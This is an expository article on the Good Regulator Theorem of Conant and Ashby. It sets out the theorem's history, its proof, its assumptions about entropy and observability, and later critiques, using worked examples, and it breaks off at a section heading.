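# The Good Regulator Theorem: must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

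## The question and the terms needed to state it

The Good Regulator Theorem is a mathematical result in cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener described in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator acts to hold some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Some regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest of these choose their action as a function of the state of the system they regulate. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved the theorem in a 1970 paper with a much bolder title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

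Ashby (1903–1972) came to the subject from psychiatry. He worked in English mental hospitals from 1930 and kept a journal about how a nervous system might organise itself. His daughter Jill's *Biography* on ashby.info describes the journal as a retreat from his daily work. In November 1946 he used it to sketch an "isomorphism making machine". Sixteen months later the idea had become the homeostat, which he and an assistant built from four surplus bomb-control units. The University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* calls the homeostat the first mechanical demonstration of "ultrastability", a machine's capacity to change its own settings until its variables return to a safe range. Ashby then wrote two influential books, and he worked at the University of Illinois in Urbana from 1961 to 1970.

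Conant taught information engineering at the same university's Chicago campus and later edited Ashby's writings as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969), published a year before the theorem, linked regulation to the information shared between a regulator and the system it opposes. That work suggested to Conant and Ashby that regulating might require modelling.

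### Optional or unavoidable

By 1970 people were modelling many kinds of systems to control them. Conant and Ashby list the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banking centres. The builders of these models hoped that a model would help, but nobody had shown that one was necessary, and a sponsor could always decide that some other method was better and the model a waste of time. The question was whether regulating a system requires a model of it or whether building one is just one method among many.

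Conant and Ashby had one practical use in mind for an answer. A designer who has to regulate the traffic around an airport, for example, might begin by modelling the flows of aircraft. If regulation requires a model, the designer need not worry that someone will judge this work useless, and also knows where to start on the next job.

Conant and Ashby also wanted to apply the theorem to the brain. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, but as far as they knew, only as a possibility. A proof of necessity would show that a brain must build such models to keep its owner alive, and they hoped it would found a "theoretical neurology".

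They did not cite the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who gave a well-known version of the suggestion. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) began with the fact that thought can predict events. An engineer can work out that a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge and sending a train over it. Craik broke this into three steps: the engineer translates the outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a bridge or an expectation about one. Machines can do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies and so reproduces the rise and fall of the water at a given port. Craik called such a device a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the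 same way in the respects that matter at the time.

His hypothesis was that the nervous system is a device of this kind. An organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise. He argued that a model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker and more convenient than the real thing, which is why shipbuilders tested a model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank. This is a strong argument for having a model, but it leaves open whether an organism could do without one, which is the question Conant and Ashby wanted to settle.

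### System, regulator and outcome

Conant and Ashby's standard example of regulation, which follows an earlier analysis by Gerd Sommerhoff, is a hunter shooting at a pheasant in flight. The disturbances include the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and any awkwardness in the hunter's stance. They act on the system, S, which is everything about the moving bird and the gun except the hunter's brain. The regulator, R, is what happens in that brain. Together S and R determine the outcome, Z, which is whether the shot hits the bird. In their airport example, the disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R is what happens in the control tower, and Z is the result, good or bad.

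A function that Conant and Ashby write as ψ (the Greek letter psi) turns each pair of regulator action and system state into an outcome, so that Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator cannot alter ψ. All it controls is its own action. If the pheasant can only go left or right, and the hunter can only aim left or right, then ψ is a small table:

| | Bird goes left | Bird goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter aims left** | hit | miss |
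| **Hunter aims right** | miss | hit |

The hunter's policy is his rule for choosing where to aim given what he sees, and it may involve chance. Suppose he aims left nine times in ten when the bird goes left. We can write this as P(R = aim left | S = bird left) = 0.9, where the bar means "given that". It is a conditional probability because it covers only the occasions when the bird goes left. It can differ considerably from the overall probability that he aims left, which is 0.5 if he is equally accurate when the bird goes right and birds go each way equally often. In their proof, Conant and Ashby describe a regulator using only the complete set of these conditional probabilities, P(R | S).

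To judge how well a regulator does, they use entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability one half, each of which contributes ½ × 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will seldom be surprised. For a coin with two heads the entropy is zero.

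The same figures apply to the hunter. If he picks a side at random, he hits half the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. If he hits nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if he never misses, it is zero. It is also zero if he misses every bird, because entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, not which outcome anyone wanted.

### Mappings, and mappings that keep structure

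A mapping, or function, is a rule that gives each input exactly one output. "Bird left, aim left; bird right, aim right" is a mapping from S to R. The nine-in-ten policy isn't a mapping, since the same state can lead to either aim. A policy is a mapping when every conditional probability in it is either 0 or 1.

A mapping can give two inputs the same output. Suppose the pheasant has a third possible course, high and to the left, and the hunter aims left for both left-hand courses. He is still following a mapping, but someone who sees only his aim cannot tell which of those two courses the bird took. A mapping that never merges inputs in this way is called one-to-one, or injective, so its input can always be worked out from its output. A hunter who always aims left is also following a mapping, one that merges all the inputs. Craik saw a danger in some kinds of merging, because a symbol or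 neural pattern that stands for two distinct types of thing is liable to mislead.

So far, a mapping only pairs things off. To say what a model is, Conant and Ashby needed something that also respects how the things are put together, and they found the everyday word "model" hard to define. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model. A relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights presumably counts too, and perhaps a subway map on which only the connections are right. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and turned to two ideas from algebra.

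The first term is homomorphism, which can be illustrated with a 24-hour clock and a 12-hour clock. Each hour on the 24-hour clock maps to the corresponding hour on the 12-hour clock, so 3 and 15 both map to 3. Starting from 15, we can advance the 24-hour clock to 16 and then map that to 4, or map 15 to 3 first and then advance the 12-hour clock to 4. The two routes give the same result from every starting hour, which makes the mapping a homomorphism, even though it loses the difference between morning and afternoon. If the hours were paired at random, the two routes would generally give different results.

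An isomorphism is a homomorphism that loses no information. For example, the 24-hour dial and a 24-hour digital display can replace each other because each hour on the dial has its own reading on the display, no reading is left over, and an hour's advance on one corresponds to an hour's advance on the other.

For machines that receive inputs, the definition has the same form. Write δ(s, i) for the state to which a machine moves from state s on input i, and δ′ for the corresponding rule in a second machine. The second machine is a homomorphic image of the first if there is a mapping h₁ between their states and a mapping h₂ between their inputs such that, for every s and i,

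h₁(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h₁(s), h₂(i)),

with a matching equation for their outputs. On the left the first machine runs and the result is then translated. On the right the translation comes first and the second machine runs.

### What "has a model" can mean

The phrase "has a model" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

In the weakest sense, a regulator contains a model of a system if its actions depend on the system's state. Conant and Ashby describe their theorem similarly, saying that the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". The float valve in a water tank contains a model in this sense, because the float drops with the water level and opens the valve.

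In a second sense, a regulator contains a model if its internal states carry information about the system. The float valve qualifies here too, because the float's position shows how full the tank is. If the system affects the regulator's action only through these internal states, they must carry some information about the system, though perhaps only briefly and no more than the action needs. But a state can carry information without affecting any action, as in a gauge that shows the water level accurately and controls nothing.

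Craik's sense of "model" is stronger and requires internal states that the regulator *uses* to predict the system. A harbour master who uses a tide predictor to decide when to open a gate has a model in this sense, but the float valve does not, because no part of it predicts the water level.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) draw a different distinction in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, between *being* a model and *having* one. A regulator is a model, roughly, if it behaves like a coarse-grained version of the system. It has a model if an observer can read its internal states as beliefs about the system, and those beliefs change consistently as new input arrives. The equivalent term in machine learning, "world model", has just as wide a range of meanings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats a probabilistic model of causes as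 a very strong sense of the term, and looks for a definition that also covers much weaker senses.

Claims about any of these can be behavioural, about which action follows which input, or structural, about what is inside the thing that acts. Suppose two hunters never miss. One computes the bird's flight path, while the other has learned through long practice a fixed aim for each combination of approach angle and wind. If they always aim at the same point, the same behavioural claims are true of both, even though only one computes a path. To tell which one does, an observer can't rely on watching the shots and would have to look inside, or prove that nothing with a different inside could have produced the same shots.

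In control theory, the internal model principle is meant as a structural claim. The explainer *The Internal Model Principle* quotes its usual statement, that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment "in its internal structure". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, applies the distinction to the 1970 result. A regulator may be *equivalent* to one that reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, without reconstructing anything itself. Equivalence might be enough for the designer at the airport, but the theory of the brain needs more, because Conant and Ashby expected their proof to predict "modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek".

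### The dispute

The title has become famous. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, puts the paper's citations at over 1,700, and *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* has a chapter on it, Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*. People still accept the title's claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects attempts to derive machine consciousness from the theorem, but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

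The proof is short, and critics say that it does not prove what the title claims. Wentworth suggests that the title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Virgo and colleagues are more sympathetic to the intuition and offer their own theorem to support it, but they too hold that the original does not strictly succeed even in its own terms. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* acknowledges that the original paper has inspired many people, but objects that its theorem relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

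## The 1970 theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator follow from the system's states by a mapping, h, from S to R. "Optimal" means that no other regulator gives the outcome a lower entropy. They explain only in the last lines of the proof that "simplest" means the regulator never picks its action at random.

The assumptions are harder to find, because Conant and Ashby spread them over the paper. A commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper partly because its hypotheses and conclusion were unclear. Put together, the assumptions are these:

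1. An action and a state together always produce the same outcome, through the function ψ. The sets of actions, states and outcomes are finite.
2. Each state s has a fixed probability p(s), which the regulator cannot influence.
3. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities P(R | S), and any such set is available. The action can therefore depend on the exact state, as if the regulator could see all of it.
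4. Success means making H(Z) as small as possible, whichever outcomes that favours.
5. All optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

The theorem does not require anything to be linear or continuous. The outcomes need not be quantities either, so Z could be the species of fish that a trawler catches.

Under these assumptions the probability of an outcome z is

p(z) = Σ p(s) P(r | s),

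where the sum runs over all pairs of action and state for which ψ(r, s) = z. The regulator controls only the factor P(r | s). If in some state it takes one action more often and another less often, it moves probability from one outcome to another, unless both actions lead to the same outcome. The proof turns on what such a move does to the entropy.

### Unequal probabilities have lower entropy

Conant and Ashby state without proof that making two of the probabilities in a distribution more unequal always lowers its entropy, and their proof of the theorem relies on this fact.

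A little calculus confirms it. Take two outcomes with probabilities a and b, where a is at least as large as b, and move an amount δ from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. The other outcomes contribute what they did before, so only two terms of the entropy change:

(a + δ) log₂(1/(a + δ)) + (b − δ) log₂(1/(b − δ)).

The derivative of this expression with respect to δ is log₂((b − δ)/(a + δ)). When δ is above zero, the fraction is less than one and its logarithm is negative, so the entropy keeps falling until the less likely outcome has no probability left. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.52 bits. Moving 0.1 from the second to the first lowers the entropy to 1.49 bits, and moving the whole 0.4 lowers it to 0.72 bits.

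Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reaches the same result by splitting the draw into two stages. The first stage settles whether the outcome is one of the two in question, which happens with probability λ = a + b. The second settles which outcome it is. The total entropy is then

H(Z) = λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y) + g(λ),

where Z′ is the choice between the two outcomes, Y is the choice among all the others, and g(λ) is the entropy of the first stage. Moving probability between the two outcomes leaves λ alone, so it affects only H(Z′). That is the entropy of a biased coin, which falls as the bias grows.

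### One outcome for each state

The main step in Conant and Ashby's proof is a lemma that, in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome. The lemma holds for every optimal regulator, simple or not.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome, z₂. If z₁ has the higher total probability across all states, the regulator can take r₁ slightly more often in state s and r₂ slightly less often. This moves probability from z₂ to z₁ and changes nothing else, so the two probabilities become more unequal and the entropy falls. If z₂ is more likely, the opposite change lowers the entropy, and if they are equally likely, either change does. In every case a better regulator exists, so the original one was not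 optimal.

The hunter who hits nine birds in ten, leaving 0.47 bits of entropy, illustrates the lemma. If he improves to 95 in a hundred when the bird goes left, his overall rate rises to 92.5 per cent and the entropy falls to 0.38 bits. He can keep improving this way until he never misses. A hunter who hits only one bird in ten could lower the entropy by missing more often.

The lemma needs a small exception, which Conant and Ashby do not mention, for states with probability zero. In such a state, the regulator can do anything without affecting the entropy.

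The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. A regulator can have the form it describes and still be as bad as possible. For example, the hunter who always aims left follows a mapping and produces one definite outcome in each state, but if birds go each way equally often, he does no better than if he aimed at random.

The proof does not need the assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, because it derives a contradiction by altering a single optimal regulator and never compares two. Conant and Ashby knew that very different distributions can share the minimal entropy, but set the possibility aside because they thought it would "merely complicate" the proof. Wentworth keeps the assumption in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* to avoid "extra legwork".

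This is fortunate, because the assumption would rule out even the hunter example, where always hitting and always missing are both optimal policies but have opposite distributions of outcomes.

Harwood argues in a follow-up post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, that the assumption is unnecessary, and gives a different proof that does without it. Suppose a regulator randomises between two actions in some situation. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action there, and B the distribution if it always took the second. By randomising, the regulator gets a mixture of A and B. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, a property called concavity. Four cases then cover everything:

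- If A has the lower entropy, the regulator does best by always taking the first action.
- If B has the lower entropy, it does best by always taking the second.
- If A and B have equal entropy but are different distributions, either action will do, and any mixture of the two is worse.
- If A and B are the same distribution, randomising does no harm.

The third case is the one that Conant and Ashby wanted to set aside, and it causes no trouble.

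### Removing the remaining randomness

The lemma still allows an optimal regulator to choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. The last step of the proof removes this randomness by picking, for each state, one of the actions the regulator sometimes takes and having it take that action every time. The outcome in each state stays the same, so the distribution of Z is unchanged and the regulator is still optimal. Each state now has a single action, so all the conditional probabilities are 0 or 1, and the policy is a mapping from S to R. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense".

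Conant and Ashby assume that an optimal regulator exists. With finitely many states and actions, the steps of their proof also show that one does. Wherever a regulator randomises between two outcomes, shifting probability towards the likelier one until one of the actions is no longer used does not raise the entropy. Removing any randomisation between actions that give the same outcome leaves the entropy unchanged. Together, these steps turn any regulator into a mapping with the same or lower entropy. There are only finitely many mappings, so one of them has the lowest entropy, and no randomising regulator can do better.

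This is probably the most useful part of the theorem for a designer. Conant and Ashby point out that the search for the best regulator need only cover the mappings. With three states and three actions, there are 27 mappings, compared with infinitely many policies that involve chance.

Harwood works through an example of this size, with three equally likely states. In s₁, action r₁ leads to z₁ and r₂ leads to z₃. In s₂, actions r₂ and r₃ both lead to z₁. In s₃ the regulator can also obtain z₁. Consider a regulator that always obtains z₁ in s₂ and s₃ but tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in s₁. Outcome z₁ then has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and z₃ has the remaining 1/6. The entropy is

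H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

This regulator breaks the rule in the lemma because its two actions in s₁ lead to different outcomes. Overall z₁ is the more likely outcome, so the regulator should take r₁ every time. Then z₁ is certain and the entropy is zero.

Suppose that the regulator always takes r₁ in s₁ but tosses a coin between r₂ and r₃ in s₂. Both actions lead to z₁, so the entropy is still zero. The regulator is optimal although its policy is not a mapping. The last step of the proof makes the policy a mapping by having the regulator always take r₂ in s₂, or always r₃. Both choices satisfy Conant and Ashby's criterion equally well, so there can be several simplest optimal regulators.

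### The best mapping depends on how often each state occurs

In Harwood's example, the regulator can reach z₁ from every state, so it can make z₁ certain whatever the states' probabilities. If no single outcome can be reached from every state, some spread in outcomes is unavoidable, and the best mapping may depend on those probabilities.

Suppose that s₂ always leads to z₁ and s₃ always leads to z₂, whatever the regulator does. The regulator's action affects the outcome only in s₁, where r₁ leads to z₁ and r₂ leads to z₂. The table gives the entropy of the outcome for two sets of probabilities of s₁, s₂ and s₃, listed in that order.

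| What the regulator does in s₁ | Probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always r₁, giving z₁ | 0.88 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Always r₂, giving z₂ | 1.00 bits | 0.88 bits |

With the first set of probabilities, z₁ already receives 0.5 from s₂, and z₂ receives 0.3 from s₃. Adding the 0.2 from s₁ to z₁ makes the split 0.7 to 0.3, while adding it to z₂ makes the split even, which is the worst possible, so the regulator should choose z₁. When s₂ and s₃ swap probabilities, it should choose z₂. The right action in s₁ changes because the probabilities of the other states have changed, even though s₁ has the same probability, available actions and outcomes as before. Tossing a coin is better than following the wrong mapping, but worse than following the right one.

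Conant and Ashby write that if the probabilities of the states drift slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which they are roughly constant, and h changes along with them. They call the result a "time-varying model". Harwood writes that a different distribution over S changes the final entropy but not "the properties of a good regulator". This is correct if the property is being a mapping, but the same mapping need not stay optimal.

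The example also shows how minimising entropy differs from pursuing a preferred outcome. If z₁ were worth more than z₂, a regulator that could see the state would choose z₁ in s₁ without regard to s₂ and s₃. Wentworth notes that when the aim is minimal entropy, a decision in one situation can affect which decision is best in another.

A regulator whose best policy depends on p(S) can be optimal only relative to some distribution, and it isn't always clear which one to use. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) objects that the theorem has been proved only in limited settings, and offers a version that needs no distribution. It uses algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. A regulator counts as good if the sequence of readings from the world is less complex with the regulator than without it. Ruffini proves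 that a larger reduction more strongly favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of algorithmic information. This version applies to a single run of events, but its conclusion is a matter of degree, whereas Conant and Ashby make a yes-or-no claim about the form of the simplest optimal policy.

### "Every" and "the simplest"

The regulator that tosses a coin between r₂ and r₃ is a counterexample to the title of the 1970 paper. It is optimal because it achieves zero entropy, the lowest possible value. But its action is not a function of the state, so it is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. In their first comment on the theorem, they accept that not all optimal regulators are models and call the exceptions "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues therefore read the theorem as showing only that some good regulators are models.

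The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point. Its summary restricts the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", but its title omits simplicity. In the closing discussion, Conant and Ashby write that "success in regulation implies that a sufficiently similar model must have been built". They limit this claim to the cases the proof covers, but the coin-tossing regulator is one of those cases and succeeds without being a model.

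The proof supports "every" only for outcomes. The lemma shows, without appealing to simplicity, that the outcome is a function of the state under every optimal regulator. For actions, the proof establishes only that at least one optimal regulator follows a mapping. A commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* reduces the theorem to the claim that there is a deterministic way to minimise the entropy of the outcome, which fairly summarises the result about actions but leaves out the lemma.

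Every optimal regulator follows a mapping if, in each state, different actions always lead to different outcomes. The lemma allows an optimal regulator only one outcome in each state, and only one action produces it, so the regulator cannot choose at random. The hunter's case meets this condition, since one aim gives a hit and the other a miss. But the condition is demanding, because different actions often give the same result. If two aircraft can land safely in either order, and safe landing is all that matters, the control tower can pick the order at random and still be an optimal regulator.

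### Does "simplest" mean "without needless randomness"?

Outside those special systems, the conclusion about actions depends on what "simplest" means. Conant and Ashby call their reading obvious and give no other argument for it. Harwood explains that reading as having no unnecessary randomness, and leaves readers to judge whether the requirement is convincing.

A designer can reasonably prefer a mapping to a randomising policy. A mapping needs one entry for each state, whereas a randomising policy needs a list of probabilities and something to generate the random choices. An engineer writing a control program would leave out this extra machinery, since the mapping already makes the entropy as low as it can go.

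The case is weaker for regulators that nobody designed. Muscles and nerves are noisy, and suppressing noise usually takes more machinery than tolerating it. Suppose a hunter's grip varies a little from shot to shot without affecting his aim. He is unnecessarily complex by Conant and Ashby's criterion, but a hunter with a perfectly repeatable grip would need finer control of his hands.

Another commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes a variant of the theorem that offers a fairly natural remedy for this kind of noise. It considers only the "consequential" parts of the regulator and the system, meaning those that can affect the outcome. Two grips whose difference never affects the outcome would then count as the same action, and the randomness would disappear from the description. But the remedy does not work for actions that are interchangeable in one state and not in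 another. In Harwood's example, r₁ and r₂ differ in s₁, while r₂ and r₃ are interchangeable in s₂.

Conant and Ashby's criterion also treats all mappings that don't involve chance as equally simple. In the example with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, one optimal mapping takes r₁ in every state. Another takes r₁ in s₁, r₂ in s₂ and r₁ in s₃. Most people would call the first simpler, since it ignores the state, though it would be odd to call it a model. In their later versions of the theorem, Wentworth and Harwood also require a simple regulator to respond in the same way to any two observations that carry the same information about the system. This requirement does not distinguish the two mappings either, because each state the regulator sees gives it different information.

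Other measures of simplicity can even favour randomness. Suppose that a caretaker has three keys for three doors and can see which door he is facing. Key A opens doors 1 and 3, key B opens doors 1 and 2, and key C opens doors 2 and 3. Any policy that uses only keys that fit will open the door every time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. No key fits all three doors, so a mapping from doors to keys must use at least two keys, for example B for doors 1 and 2, and A for door 3. The caretaker would do just as well by picking at random between the two keys that fit each door. "Use any key that fits" is arguably the simpler rule, since he does not have to remember which key he assigned to each door.

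The two policies also differ in how much the key reveals about the door. Someone who does not know which door the caretaker is facing has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. If the caretaker follows the mapping, key A identifies the door, while key B leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely, so the key reveals about 0.92 bits on average. If he picks at random, every key leaves two doors equally likely and reveals only about 0.58 bits. No mapping that always opens the door reveals less than 0.92 bits. If information is hard to obtain or pass on, a designer might naturally take "simplest" to mean "depending as little as possible on the state of the system". Under that definition the theorem would be false, because the simplest optimal caretaker would choose his keys at random.

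## What counts as good regulation and what the regulator can see

The proof concerns regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome, but entropy is only one of three standards of success in the 1970 paper. Conant and Ashby begin with an older one, due to Sommerhoff, in which some of the possible outcomes form a set G of good ones. At an airport, G would include every safe landing. A disturbance d puts the system into a state φ(d) and leads the regulator to an action ρ(d). The regulator is good if

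ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G for every d.

The second standard applies to outcomes on a numerical scale and requires a small root-mean-square (RMS) deviation, the square root of the average squared deviation. The third standard is small entropy.

It is easy to find cases where entropy and RMS deviation disagree, although Conant and Ashby thought the two tend to agree except in cases a mathematician could devise. Suppose a household wants its living room at 20°C and accepts anything from 19 to 21°C. The table compares four thermostats.

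| Room temperature | Always within 19–21°C? | RMS deviation from 20°C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 20 and 21°C equally often | yes | 0.82°C | 1.58 bits |
| 20°C, but 21.5°C one time in 100 | no | 0.15°C | 0.08 bits |
| 20°C, but 40°C one time in 100 | no | 2.0°C | 0.08 bits |
| Always 177°C | no | 157°C | 0 bits |

Which thermostat is best depends on the standard. Only the first always stays in the accepted range, the second has the smallest RMS deviation, and the fourth has the lowest entropy. The second and third have the same entropy because entropy depends on how often each outcome occurs, not on how far apart the outcomes are.

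The fourth thermostat comes from a primer on the theorem by Daniel Scholten, who imagined one that almost always brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C). Harwood repeats the example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* and concludes that low entropy is better thought of as necessary or desirable for good regulation than as sufficient. "Desirable" is the safer word, because the first thermostat does everything the household asks yet has the highest entropy of the four. Keeping the outcome within G only limits the entropy to at most log₂ k, where k is the number of outcomes in G.

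### Narrowing the outcome and choosing where it falls

One defence of the entropy standard is that narrowing the range of outcomes is the hard part of regulation, while choosing where the range falls is separate and easier. Ashby had already distinguished the two in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A perfect thermostat has to keep the temperature within close limits, and those limits have to be the desired ones. Ashby concentrated on the first requirement. A buyer who tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances will prefer the one whose temperature record doesn't show when someone put a cold flask in it.

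The book also contains an argument for treating the target separately. In this table, adapted from one of Ashby's, the regulator sees the state and then picks an action:

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | b | a | c |
| **s₂** | a | c | b |
| **s₃** | c | b | a |

To hold the outcome at a, the regulator answers s₁, s₂ and s₃ with r₂, r₁ and r₃. To hold it at b, it answers with r₁, r₃ and r₂. Either way, it must distinguish all three states and respond differently to each. Once it can do that, someone else can choose the target, as a householder does by turning a dial. Ashby concluded that if one party can regulate the outcome perfectly, another can control it completely.

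This works because the regulator can hold any of the three outcomes steady. In another of Ashby's tables, with five states and four actions, the regulator can obtain a in every state, b in only three of the five, and c in none. If the states are equally likely, a regulator that obtains b as often as possible does so three times in five, and the entropy of the outcome is at least 0.97 bits. A regulator that always obtains a reduces the entropy to zero but is no use to someone who wants b. The choice of target is separate from the goal of low entropy only if the regulator could hold the outcome steady at any target someone might choose.

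A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an example in which the regulator minimises entropy by doing nothing. A city's streets tend to fill with garbage, and attempts to clean them don't always succeed. If cleaning works on seven days in ten, the entropy of the result is 0.88 bits, but it is zero if nobody cleans, because the streets are then always filthy.

In his textbook, Ashby avoided this difficulty by assuming that the goal was settled first. A cat has to keep itself dry and a fish has to keep itself wet, so we cannot discuss regulation until we know which is wanted. The 1970 paper also starts with a goal, the set G, but then defines success without it. Wentworth brings preferences back by replacing entropy with expected utility. Ruffini applies his measure of compressibility to a weighted error, so the target enters the calculation. But a long run of identical large errors is about as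 compressible as a long run of zeros, so this alone does not exclude the 350°F thermostat.

### The diagram and the proof

Wentworth also objects that Conant and Ashby solve a different problem from the one they pose. In their first diagram, the disturbance D acts on both the system S and the regulator R, so the regulator responds to D. In their proof, the regulator responds to S and can follow any policy P(R | S). Wentworth points out that the two problems are not equivalent and that Conant and Ashby do not mention the change.

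An observer can write down P(R | S) whatever the regulator sees, by recording how often each action accompanies each state. But the proof of the lemma changes these probabilities, improving a regulator by altering what it does in one state while leaving its behaviour in all other states the same. A regulator that cannot tell that state from another cannot make this change.

Suppose the hunter is shooting in mist and judges the pheasant's direction correctly nine times in ten, whichever way it goes. He always aims where he thinks the bird is going. If birds go each way equally often, no policy available to him gives a lower entropy. He never chooses at random, but when the bird goes left, he misjudges it and aims right one time in ten. He is optimal and as simple as he could be, but his aim is not a function of S, so the theorem's conclusion does not hold for him.

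Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the same restriction with a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator sees only the first five. Suppose the bits are random, the regulator can flip any of them, and the outcome is the resulting string. If the regulator saw all ten bits, it could turn every string into ten zeros, reducing the entropy to zero. Because it sees only five, it can set those to zero, but the others stay random and leave five bits of entropy. The policy that would remove this entropy can be written as a set of probabilities P(R | S), but this regulator can't follow it because it depends on bits the regulator doesn't see.

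Wentworth's repair is to assume that whatever the regulator sees fully determines S. The regulator can then work out the state, so every policy P(R | S) is available to it again and the proof goes through. Wentworth suspects that Conant and Ashby intended this. Their notation supports this reading, since they define φ as a mapping from disturbances to states and let the regulator respond to the same disturbances.

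For the repair to work, "simplest" must exclude regulators that respond needlessly to the cause of a state, as well as those that act needlessly at random. Suppose that snow and a mechanical fault can leave the aircraft around an airport in exactly the same positions with the same fuel, and that two of them, A and B, can land safely in either order. A control tower might land A first in snow and B first after a fault. This rule involves no chance, but the tower's action is not a function of S, because the same state leads to different actions.

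The repair excludes every regulator with incomplete information, including the hunter in the mist. The proof assumes that the regulator's inputs, whatever they are, reveal all of S. Conant and Ashby did not specify the inputs, and they thought this made the theorem more general because it could then apply to more than one arrangement of causes. Wentworth and Harwood later proved versions for partial information, in which the action depends on the posterior instead of the state.

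### Sensing the cause or the error

In Conant and Ashby's second diagram, the regulator detects a disturbance only through its effect on the system. They call this error-controlled regulation and contrast it with cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator detects the disturbance directly.

A cow has both kinds. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby describe putting a sensitive temperature recorder in the cow's brain and blowing ice-cold air past the animal. The recorded temperature rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the nervous system responds before the blood can cool. The error-controlled centre is normally only a reserve.

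Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. They rely on Conant's 1969 analysis, which distinguished error control from cause control. In that analysis, error control conserves the information that flows from the disturbance to the outcome, so some variation must remain, while cause control can in principle remove it all.

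Ashby's textbook gives a simple version of the reasoning. A regulator that senses only the outcome gets information about the disturbance only through changes in the outcome. The steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it gets, and if it held the outcome perfectly constant, it would get none.

A short proof makes this exact for a single round of regulation. Let the action be a function of the outcome, r = f(z), and assume that under any fixed action, different states produce different outcomes. Suppose two different states s and s′ both led to the outcome z. The regulator would take the action f(z) in both, so ψ(f(z), s) and ψ(f(z), s′) would both equal z, which the assumption forbids. Different states therefore lead to different outcomes, so H(Z) cannot be lower than H(S), the value it would have under a fixed action.

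Real thermostats do better because they act repeatedly and disturbances last. A cold night goes on for hours, so half a degree lost now is a good guide to how the room will cool over the next few minutes. Conant described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. If the weather changed completely at random from moment to moment, past errors would not help predict the next one. Ashby added that small errors are often tolerable. A land animal can lose a fair amount of water before it dies of thirst, and the early loss gives it the information it needs to prevent a fatal one.

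The argument therefore rules out only perfect regulation against disturbances that keep bringing something new, which is less than the word "inferior" suggests. An error can still die away once a disturbance has settled, and integral control, a standard engineering method, achieves this when the disturbance is constant. Cause control also has a weakness that Conant and Ashby pass over. A purely cause-controlled regulator never checks the result, so the cow's skin has to detect every cause of heat loss and respond by the right amount.

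### The household thermostat

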